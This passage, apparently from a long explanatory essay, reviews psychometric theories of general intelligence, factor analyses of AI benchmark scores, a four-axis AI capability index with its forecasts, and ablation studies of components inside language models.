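John Carroll combined the two approaches in a hierarchy. In 1993 he published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test scores. He grouped tests into factors, then analysed the correlations between those factors to find broader ones. This gave three levels, with narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom. About eight broad abilities, including fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (using acquired knowledge), are in the middle, and human g is at the top.

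Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid from crystallized intelligence, and John Horn extended the distinction to a longer list of abilities. In the late 1990s, Kevin McGrew merged their work with Carroll's into what became CHC (Cattell-Horn-Carroll) theory. Diagrams of the theory usually put g, the general factor, at the top, although Horn rejected the idea of a general factor.

*Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes wide agreement that abilities form a hierarchy with g, the general factor, at the top. The middle level, which consists of broad abilities, is more controversial. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argued in 2019 that the evidence for many of these abilities is weak, because the general factor accounts for most of what the scores on modern intelligence tests have in common. If they are right, a profile of separate broad abilities may add little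 to a person's overall score. That would make it harder to justify using the broad abilities as a ready-made list of components.

### Four explanations of the same correlations

Spearman knew that a correlation does not show what causes it. He pointed out that two people's wealth may rise and fall together because both own shares in the same company, while the weather may correlate with sunspots through a more complicated interaction of forces. He called determining the nature of the common element in his own data "a later and very different task".

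van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, therefore treat g as two things. As a factor it is well established, but as a mechanism that causes the correlations it is much more controversial.

The general factor could reflect a single underlying cause. Spearman proposed a kind of mental energy, and later candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size. If every test correlated at 0.71 with such a cause and had nothing else in common, any two tests would correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. This is the simplest explanation, but van der Maas and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what the cause is.

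**Sampling.** Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 independent elements, so a person who is strong in one is no more likely to be strong in another. Each test draws at random on half of them, and a person's score is the total strength of those 50 elements. Two tests will share about 25 elements. Only the shared elements make the scores rise and fall together, so

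correlation ≈ 25 / 50 = 0.5

Now suppose people take six such tests. The first principal component is the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. Here it is roughly the sum of all six, and its share of the variation is

(1 + 5 × 0.5) / 6 = 58%

Each test has a correlation of 1 with itself and 0.5 with each of the other five tests, so the first component accounts for about 58% of the variance and each of the other five components for only about 8%. If each test drew on 30 elements instead of 50, the correlations would be about 0.3 and the first component would still account for 42%. Thomson's model can therefore produce a first component whose share of the variance is in the range that psychologists usually find in people.

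The sum of the six scores would also be useful for prediction, correlating at about 0.65 with the score on a seventh test of the same kind. A researcher could call this sum "general intelligence" and make good forecasts with it, but would never find a part of the mind that corresponded to it.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to Thomson's model. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, although they ought to draw on few elements. Repeating digits forwards seems to need much the same elements as repeating them backwards, yet scores on the two correlate only modestly. Brain damage can destroy one ability and spare others, whereas losing a random set of elements should slightly lower scores on nearly every test. These are good objections to purely random sampling, but tests might still share processes in a more organised way.

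Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory in 2016. They argue that a test requires some processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes, and some executive processes, such as keeping the goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Tests with very different material require many of the same executive processes, so their scores correlate. On this theory, human g is an index of several overlapping processes.

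On this theory, strength in one kind of process can't fully make up for weakness in another. As a simplified example, suppose someone has a 60% chance of meeting a puzzle's executive demands and a 90% chance of meeting its spatial demands. If the two chances are independent, the person has a 54% chance of solving it. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 60%.

**Mutualism.** van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that mental processes start out uncorrelated and become correlated because they help one another to grow. For example, better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies make more efficient use of short-term memory. They adapted an equation that biologists use for populations of species:

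dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of process i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it grows. The growth rate aᵢ and the limit Kᵢ, the level the process would reach without help, differ from person to person. Mᵢⱼ is how much process j helps process i, and the sum covers every process except i.

One simulation modeled 1,000 people with 16 mental processes each, and each process had its own limit on growth. The limits were independent, so a person with a high limit for memory was no more likely to have a high limit for language. When the processes did not help one another grow, their final levels were uncorrelated. When every process helped every other with a strength of 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well.

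We can see why by setting growth to zero, which gives the final level of each process:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

With 16 processes and M at 0.05, solving these equations together gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

A process whose limit is 3 would stop at 3 by itself. Together, 16 processes with that limit all reach 12. All 16 equations include the same sum of limits, so a person with a high sum will do better at everything. But one person's sum may be high because of memory and another's because of language, so two people with the same g need not have the same strengths.

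The model can also reproduce a hierarchy like Carroll's. Van der Maas and colleagues divided the 16 processes into four groups, so that processes reinforced each other strongly within a group and weakly across groups. Factor analysis then produced four correlated factors with a general factor above them.

Mutualism also fits the results of a 1949 study, which found almost no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and performance at 18, while scores from later childhood predicted adult scores much better. In the simulations, early levels also predict final levels poorly, because the processes have not yet had time to affect one another. However, infant tests measure rather different things from adult tests, which could also explain part of the finding.

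The simulations prove that a general factor can appear without a general cause. They don't prove that human minds develop this way, because the researchers chose how strongly the processes help one another. In the simplest case, the mutualism model and the one-cause model imply exactly the same correlations, so testing more adults once each could never distinguish the two models.

### Differences between people and parts within a person

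Factor analysis of this kind explains why some people score higher than others, but not how anyone manages to answer the questions. Suppose two parts of the mind contribute to a test score, one adding 50 points in everybody and the other adding anywhere from 0 to 20. All the differences between people come from the second part, so no factor can reflect the first, even though someone who lost it would score 50 points lower.

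A part that everyone has equally produces no factor in test scores, however essential it is. Likewise, if every language model in a sample uses the same attention mechanism, that mechanism can't appear as a factor in their scores, even though none of the models would work without it.

Psychologists have long studied general mechanisms separately from individual differences. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* traces this division to a 1957 paper by Lee Cronbach, who described the two approaches as separate traditions. *Binet's Error* applies a similar distinction to development, and argues that the mechanisms that make children more intelligent as they grow up are different from those that make some people more intelligent than others.

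### Brain damage as the nearest thing to ablation

Strokes, tumours and surgery damage different areas of the brain in different patients. If damage to one area lowers scores on a test and damage elsewhere does not, this is evidence that the area helps people do the test.

Much of this work concerns the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during many kinds of difficult task. The neuroscientist John Duncan proposed that the network is the basis of fluid intelligence. Damage to the frontal lobes often leaves a patient's IQ unchanged, which seemed to conflict with his proposal. *Binet's Error* explains that Duncan answered that ordinary IQ tests also measure crystallized intelligence, which can hide a loss of fluid intelligence.

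Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tested the proposal on 80 patients in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010). Only damage to the frontal and parietal regions they had named in advance predicted a loss of fluid intelligence.

The network lies next to areas that process language, so damage to those areas could have been the real cause. To check this, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues looked again at the same 80 patients in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*. They used brain scans of healthy people to estimate how likely each point in the brain was to belong to each network, then measured how much of each patient's damage fell in each network. They also used each patient's age and performance on a word-reading test to estimate how well the patient would have scored before the injury.

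Patients with more damage to the multiple-demand network had lost more fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.30. For damage to the language network, the correlation was 0.04. The researchers also tested verbal fluency, in which patients list as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. After the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence, fluency correlated at −0.28 with damage to the language network and had no significant relationship with damage to the multiple-demand network. This rules out the explanation that larger injuries simply make people worse at everything.

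A correlation of −0.30 means that damage to the network accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how much fluid intelligence patients lost. Some of the rest must be error, because the scores before injury were estimates. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022), a smaller study of 32 patients, found a stronger correlation of −0.53 between damage to the network and IQ on a test of fluid intelligence. The correlation weakened to −0.39 when the researchers left out nine patients who had also taken part in the 2010 study.

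The largest of these studies of fluid intelligence, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), had a different result for the multiple-demand network. In it, 227 patients and 165 healthy people attempted 12 Raven's matrix puzzles. Neither the presence nor the extent of damage to the network made a significant difference to scores. Healthy people solved 8.7 puzzles on average, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, and patients with frontal damage 7.1. Patients with damage on the right side of the frontal lobes did worst, at 6.5.

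This seriously challenges Duncan's proposal, but the comparison has weaknesses. Only 23 of the patients with brain scans had no damage to the network, while 153 had some. Cipolotti and colleagues also measured the extent of damage as the share of a patient's injury that fell inside the network, whereas the other two studies measured the volume of damage there. By Cipolotti and colleagues' measure, a tiny injury entirely inside the network counts as more extensive than a huge one that is half inside it. In a separate analysis, damage to one part of the network, in the right frontal lobe, did predict lower scores.

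Connections between regions may matter as well. MindBlog's *Lesion mapping of our brain's general intelligence system* (2010) describes a study of 241 patients that linked lower g to damage in certain frontal and parietal areas and in the white matter connecting brain regions. The studies differ on which areas matter most, but they agree that some matter much more than others, which counts against random sampling from elements spread evenly across the brain.

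Even if Duncan is right about the network, people would also need other parts for complex activities. Loss of fluid intelligence does explain some failures. Roca, Parr and colleagues found in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* that it entirely explained why patients with frontal damage did badly at the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which people have to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning.

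More realistic tasks gave a different result. Smith and colleagues asked people to imagine they were interviewing for a job at a hotel. They had nine minutes for three sorting tasks, such as putting name tags in alphabetical order, and were told to spend as much time as possible on each, so the ideal was three minutes per task. Patients missed this by a total of 335 seconds on average, compared with 158 seconds for people without brain damage. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for fluid intelligence, and damage to the multiple-demand network did not significantly predict it.

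Patients also did worse on a test of judgement about everyday situations and were slower to switch tasks after a long run of the same one. Those who did badly on one of the three tests mostly did not do especially badly on the others, and the worst-affected patients had injuries in many different places. Smith and colleagues suggest that realistic tasks combine so many processes that damage almost anywhere can disrupt them. With only 32 patients, they could have missed weaker relationships, but the result is a reason not to assume that a short list of basic abilities will cover practical work.

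### The same factor, different forecasts

Human g is useful for prediction, whatever causes it. Krakauer notes that it predicts job performance, education and health, and that the g factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* reports that specific abilities can further improve long-term forecasts of people's lives. But these forecasts are about people, who all have roughly the same kind of brain.

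The cause of the general factor matters much more for forecasting how a machine will acquire general intelligence. If there is one underlying cause, we are in what Epoch AI calls a deep world, where a list of ten gaps would really be one gap. Thomson's model is closer to the many-skills view, because no single missing element would hold up more than its share of tasks. Under mutualism, improvement in one ability would speed up improvement in others, so a forecaster who extrapolated each ability separately would tend to expect progress later than it came. Under process overlap, weak executive processes would limit nearly every ability until someone improved them.

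These forecasts are very different, yet all four explanations can account for the positive manifold. A forecaster therefore can't use human test scores, or the positive correlations between AI benchmark scores, to decide which explanation to apply to AI.

CHC theory also can't show how much would fail if a component were missing. The theory includes the ability to store new memories because people differ in it, but almost everyone who takes the tests has it to some extent. Henry Molaison lost nearly all ability to form lasting memories of new facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. His IQ remained above average, but he needed care for the rest of his life.

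## How many dimensions AI benchmark scores have

The methods psychologists used to find human g need only a table of test scores, so researchers can apply them to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They then work out how many numbers per model, or dimensions, are needed to reproduce the table reasonably well. Most analyses find one dominant dimension, and the total ranges from one to five. A component list would have strong support if there were ten dimensions and they matched the entries on the list, but nobody has found anything like that.

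Researchers mainly use two methods to find dimensions in benchmark scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted total of scores that captures the most variation, then further totals that each capture as much as possible of what is left. Factor analysis models only the variation that tests share, and treats the rest as error or as specific to one test. Both methods find dimensions even in random numbers, so researchers often run a parallel analysis, which keeps only the dimensions that are larger than those found in random data with the same number of models and tests.

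### The main studies

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and three colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Burnell later co-wrote Google DeepMind's list of ten faculties. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They thought the scores resembled crystallized intelligence and saw little evidence of fluid intelligence, so they preferred the term "achievement".

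Later studies mostly agree that one factor dominates. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten current benchmarks, including tests of science, programming and tool use. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark correlated strongly with it, from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the first factor explained almost 70% of the variance in another dataset, but that up to three components were larger than expected by chance.

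The study with the most models is a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). It used 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 groups of questions, on subjects such as sarcasm, logic and keeping track of shuffled objects. Parallel analysis supported five factors.

Other researchers use item response models, the family that includes Epoch AI's index. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these models came from educational testing, where they allow comparisons between students who took different exams. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) tried one to 12 dimensions and chose four. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, found two. A September 2026 version of Epoch AI's index has four dimensions.

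| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell's 2023 study | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One dominant factor, 66% of variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 groups of questions | Factor analysis | Five factors, the largest with 72% or 41% of shared variance |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components | One large component, about 50%, and a borderline second |
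| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal components | One component, 90%, or 77% without the time trend |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor, 75% |
| Ai2 | 100 | 16 benchmarks | Item response model | Two dimensions |
| Four-axis index | AI models and nine groups of people | Benchmarks old and new | Item response model | Four dimensions |

The percentages are not strictly comparable with one another, or with the 40% to 60% typical of people, because they depend on which tests and test-takers a researcher includes. But simple correlations show the same general pattern. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for those in different fields, such as mathematics and coding.

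### Epoch AI's second dimension

The first component in Epoch AI's analysis has similar positive weights on benchmarks as different as science questions and computer games. The second has positive weights on tests in which a model acts as an agent, for example by operating a computer or doing office tasks in a simulated company. It has negative weights on video understanding, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics.

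An Epoch AI employee who saw these weights said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest scores on the component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

There is no obvious reason why skill at office tasks should go with weakness at video. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, so the component probably reflects one company's priorities and could disappear if Anthropic changed them. The component is also only borderline significant. Many models had not taken every benchmark, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar results, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

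### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer asked whether the AI general factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, divided them into four periods and analyzed each one separately. The results below come from the 22 models with scores on four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

| Release date | Models | Share of the first component |
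|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024 developers all took the same approach, training larger models on more data, so their models improved at everything together. Then they began to specialise. Reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024, did especially well on hard mathematics and science.

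The last period has only four models, which is too few for a parallel analysis. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average, so the observed 64% is close to what chance would produce. Some of the benchmarks had also become too easy by then. When every model scores above 90%, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks.

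There is better evidence for an earlier fall in the first component's share of the variance. In Krakauer's analysis with a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, that share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. But the third period ended as the first reasoning models came out, so reasoning models can't have caused that fall. There was only one significant component in each of the seven analyses with enough models for the test.

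Krakauer also removed the first component and examined what was left. Seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were then negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a sign that models gain in one area at the expense of another, but the calculation would produce negative correlations even without such a trade-off. After a model's overall level is subtracted, its remaining scores must roughly cancel out, so a model that is above its own level on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. With five equally weighted benchmarks, this alone would make the average correlation about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25.

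The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative because they suggest a split between hard reasoning and routine execution. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). But the correlation between mathematics and science was unstable, falling from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third.

### An index with four axes

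Most people find the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but can only guess at the science questions in GPQA. Many AI models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't put people both above and below the same models, so in September 2026 researchers extended Epoch AI's index to four abilities and added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The formula is

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

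Each θ is one of the test-taker's four abilities, and each a is that ability's weight in the benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is d, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the original index. The expected score from guessing is g, which is 0.25 for questions with four options.

Suppose a model's ability is 2 in scientific knowledge and 0 in puzzle-solving, while a person's is 0.5 and 2. On a science benchmark with four options per question, a difficulty of 2, and weights of 1.5 for scientific knowledge and 0.5 for puzzle-solving, the model should score 80% and the person 58%. On a puzzle benchmark with the same difficulty, the two weights swapped, and no chance of guessing correctly, the model should score 27% and the person 78%.

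The researchers named each axis after the benchmarks that depend on it most purely. They then extended the recent trend of the best models to estimate when AI would pass each group of people:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in September 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test | About level with a skilled generalist | Pass a domain expert by spring 2027 and a top performer by mid-2028 |
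| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group of people | Already passed |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with a skilled generalist | Pass a committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests such as BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on them | None |

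The data behind these results are sparse. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit such data equally well, and repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes.

To settle on one set of axes, the researchers added two assumptions, known as priors. The first is a strict rule that, on every axis, domain experts can't rank below skilled generalists and a committee of experts can't rank below a single expert. The second is a looser assumption that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last, especially after a long gap. The runs still produced different sets of axes with only the first assumption, but all ten produced the same four axes with both. A three-axis version with both assumptions still produced two different sets.

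The axes therefore depend partly on the assumptions, and the nudge builds some progress into the data from which the forecasts extrapolate. The researchers limited this problem by mostly using models whose abilities they could estimate well.

They also checked how well each version predicted individual scores it had not used, by adding up the log probabilities it gave those scores over the whole dataset. This total was about 1,000 higher with four axes than with one (standard error 33), and 191 higher than with three. The two assumptions added another 107.

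This is strong evidence that one scale can't describe people and AI models together. It is weaker evidence about AI models alone, because the single scale had to fit puzzles that people find easy and models find hard. The test also used scores from the existing dataset rather than from later models, so it doesn't show that four axes give better forecasts.

All ten runs fitted the scores equally well, but four placed the groups of people differently from the other six. In those six, the best models were probably above the average person on Fluid Intelligence. In the four, the best models were still below the average person on Fluid Intelligence but would soon pass every group on Agentic Capabilities. The forecast dates from the two sets of runs differ by a few months to several years. Even among the six, the 95% intervals are wide, and some extend to 2035.

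The committees of domain experts took only a mathematics benchmark and two tests of professional work in finance and law, none of which defines the agentic axis. The forecast that AI will surpass the committees on that axis by mid-2027 therefore depends heavily on the statistical model's estimate of how well such a committee would score. More scores from people would make this forecast more reliable.

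Scoring higher than people on the science axis also doesn't necessarily make a model a better scientist. Every model on that axis since 2023 scores higher than every group of people, because the tests reward knowing facts from an entire field. On the hazardous chemistry test, people with doctorates in the subject scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

### Later models are better at everything

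Two abilities can be unrelated and still produce correlated scores if developers improve both every year. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation on each of five benchmarks. Suppose it accounted for 60% on every benchmark and they had nothing else in common. Any two would then correlate at 0.6, and the first component's share would be

(1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68%

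A large first component is weak evidence of a general ability if the models span several years. Krakauer corrected for the time trend by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the benchmarks still correlated at 0.71 on average, so the time trend doesn't fully explain why the scores correlate.

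Model size is one possible explanation, since developers often release large and small models at the same time. Kearns found that controlling for the number of parameters reduced the average correlation between groups of questions from 0.64 to 0.48. The largest dimension shrank by about a fifth but remained much larger than the others.

Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In Kearns's preferred version, which includes each model's size and assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

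But Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve and without size, which gave 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size made almost no difference, so the curve must have split up the factor. How large a "general factor" is can depend on a technical choice like this, even when the scores are the same.

### Different tests give different factors

Ai2 analysed more than 34,000 questions without telling the program what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The program found two dimensions, general reasoning and safety, which includes refusing harmful requests. Safety was likely to appear because ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a collection of safety tests. Ai2 acknowledges that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

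The analysis also showed that a benchmark does not always measure what its label suggests. Researchers usually count BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety benchmark, but its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. This may be because models have to work out who did what in each question. A forecaster who used BBQ to fill in the "social" entry on a component list would mostly be measuring reasoning again.

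A set of tests can also be too narrow to reveal a dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrix puzzles with pictures. The models' scores barely correlated with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks (0.09) but correlated strongly with their ARC-AGI-2 scores (0.87, for the six models with scores on both). These samples are tiny, but the researchers may have found a single factor in their larger analysis partly because the ten benchmarks they used included no such puzzles.

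The Legacy QA axis probably reflects the history of testing more than any ability. Researchers last ran its eight most typical benchmarks on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so the axis groups tests that were in use at the same time. Lewis argues more broadly in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that models influence which benchmarks exist. Researchers tend to write tests that are hard but not impossible for current models, so a new kind of model can lead to new tests and then to new factors.

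*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which proposes a different approach, also argues that factors extracted from AI scores are hard to interpret. "Claudiness" is a good example, because the employee recognised it from the models' names rather than the tests.

### Abilities that every model lacks

Factor analysis depends on differences between test-takers, so a part of the mind that everyone has equally produces no factor, and neither does an ability that every model lacks. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores can't correlate with anything. A single factor could account for every difference between a hundred models while all of them lacked continual learning, and an analysis of their scores could never identify continual learning as what was missing.

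An item response model has a similar problem. When every AI system fails a test, the scores show only that the test is too hard for the best system, so the model places it at the hard end of the same scale as the other tests. A forecaster who trusted that scale would expect AI systems to pass the test eventually through general progress, even if passing it required an invention.

In July 2026, Mantell and Stewart introduced EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test of whether AI models can learn from experience in a complex board game. Early results suggested that they struggle to. If all models were equally bad at the game, adding EBR-bench to an analysis would not create a dimension for learning. One could appear once some models learned from experience and others did not, but by then somebody would already have found what makes this possible.

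Including human scores in the data can partly solve this problem. The Fluid Intelligence axis comes largely from puzzles on which people did well and models did badly, and a test of learning over several weeks might separate people from models in the same way. But this only works for abilities that someone has already thought of and built a test for.

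## What happens when parts are removed from AI systems

In an ablation, a researcher disables part of a model and compares the model's performance before and after. This can show that a part matters even if every model has an identical one, which factor analysis can't do because it only compares models with one another. Brain injuries gave psychologists a rough version of this experiment, but nobody chose where the damage occurred. In a neural network, a researcher can disable any part, measure the effect on thousands of questions and then restore the part exactly.

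### How an ablation works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. The main parts of each layer are attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and neurons, which then process the information at each position separately. Both produce numbers that later layers use. An ablation overwrites some of these numbers while the model is running.

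Researchers can replace a part's output with zero, with its average over many texts, or with the output it gives for a slightly different question. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of questions such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Suppose a model is given the first question, but some of its neurons are set to the values they would have for the second. If the model becomes less likely to answer 101 and more likely to answer 102, those neurons carry information about the sum.

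Showing that two components are separate takes more than damage to one task. Suppose removing part A lowers a model's algebra score from 80% to 40% but leaves its spelling score at 95%. Part A may do algebra, or algebra may be so fragile that almost any damage shows up there first. To rule out the second explanation, the researcher needs to find a part B whose removal harms spelling and spares algebra. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

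Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found an unusually clear example of removing one unit and impairing a specific ability. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and has no attention heads. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", it has to retain the information that the subject is plural, despite the singular noun next to the verb. Disabling unit 776 significantly harmed performance only when the subject was plural, and disabling unit 988 harmed it only when the subject was singular. No other unit's removal consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the harder sentences.

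### Ways an ablation can mislead

An important part can look useless if the network has a backup. Suppose two circuits can each produce the right answer. Removing either one has no effect, but removing both destroys the ability, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguished function words, such as "the", from content words. Disabling it hardly changed the model's predictions, because training had spread the same distinction over many units. The paper recommends removing the distinction from all of them at once.

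Later layers can also make up for damage to earlier ones, an effect researchers call self-repair. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that disabling random units lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and attributed the small drop to self-repair.

The opposite mistake is to credit a part with an ability when removing it has damaged the whole network. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that setting a part's output to zero can cause harm unrelated to what the part does. Some neurons have extreme values on nearly all text, and later layers have adapted to them. Zeroing these neurons puts the network in a state that never occurred during training, which may harm every task, including the one the researcher is measuring.

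Researchers can guard against this by testing unrelated tasks and by removing an equal number of other units for comparison. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) disabled the 1% of units that responded most strongly to a grammatical rule. Accuracy on grammar fell by 7.61% on average, but it also fell by 1.68% when they disabled random units, so only about six points of the drop were specific to the chosen units. Some models differed widely from the average, with drops of 20.91% in a Gemma model and 12.72% in a Mistral model. Units that responded more consistently to a rule were not reliably more important for it, so a part's activity is a poor guide to whether the network needs it.

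### Working memory

Gong's n-back study showed that a working-memory task can depend on a small set of attention heads that retrieve letters from the context window. Most language models have such heads in every layer, so it is hard to find out what the models could do without them.

Some language models avoid full attention to save computing power. They compress all the earlier text into an internal state of fixed size, much as an LSTM does. This limits what they can recall, however well developers train them. A random digit carries about 3.3 bits, so repeating 1,000 of them exactly requires about 3,300 bits. A state that can hold only 2,000 bits must lose some of the digits. Full attention avoids the problem by keeping a record of every earlier position, but that record takes more memory as the text grows. In 2024, Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved a version of this limit and found that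 models with full attention were much better at copying text and looking things up in it than models with a fixed-size state.

That experiment compares networks that developers trained separately, so it is not strictly an ablation, and the models may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that full attention matters for exact recall of long texts. The LSTM had no attention, yet it could retain one useful fact, whether the subject was singular or plural, across several words. Retaining a selected fact and retrieving an arbitrary item word for word are therefore different functions with different mechanisms. A forecaster can't use a list with a single entry for working memory to predict which of them a new kind of model will have.

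### Analogy

The most detailed evidence for any ingredient on the lists concerns a very simple form of analogy. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, sequences that follow one of two patterns. In the ABA pattern the third word repeats the first, and in the ABB pattern it repeats the second. After "lamp fish lamp" and "coin tree coin", the model should continue "rope milk" with "rope". The words are arbitrary, so knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The model was right 95% of the time.

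Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words within each example and mark each one with its role. In "lamp fish lamp", both appearances of "lamp" get role A.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look at the sequence of roles in the earlier examples and predict that the next role is A.
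3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that has role A in the current example, which is "rope".

To show that the first two groups of heads handle roles and not words, the researchers used a second prompt that rearranges the same words into the ABB pattern: "fish lamp lamp", "tree coin coin", "milk rope". The right answer to both prompts is "rope". They then ran the first prompt but gave certain heads the output they had produced on the second. The answer should stay "rope" if those heads pass on the word itself, but change to "milk" if they pass on its role, because the model would then apply ABB to "rope milk". Some heads pushed the model towards "milk", and the researchers ranked all the heads by the size of this effect. They found the retrieval heads with a similar test that kept the pattern the same and swapped the last two words.

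The researchers disabled the highest-ranked attention heads first and then continued down the ranking. For all three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead started with the lowest-ranked heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all the heads to get the same effect.

This is strong evidence that the model needs these heads for this task, and that they work roughly as described. It doesn't show that they are an analogy module, because the ablation didn't test whether the model could still do other tasks. The heads' scores for symbolic induction correlated at 0.82 with their scores for producing "function vectors", which are internal summaries of whatever task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. This suggests that the second group belongs to a more general mechanism for learning from examples, and that removing the heads would also impair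 some other tasks.

The mechanism is also only approximately symbolic. The outputs of the first two groups retained some information about the particular words, which might help explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others. The experiment covered only one model and two very short patterns, which are much simpler than an analogy that uses knowledge of water pipes to reason about electric current.

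The result still counts against Marcus's view that reliable reasoning requires a hybrid architecture, because an ordinary network developed something close to symbols through training. Yang and colleagues think it also supports the older claim that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes networks that learned a similar task from scratch. Whether the mechanisms appeared depended on the variety of the data and the length of training, not on built-in features of the architecture.

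### World models

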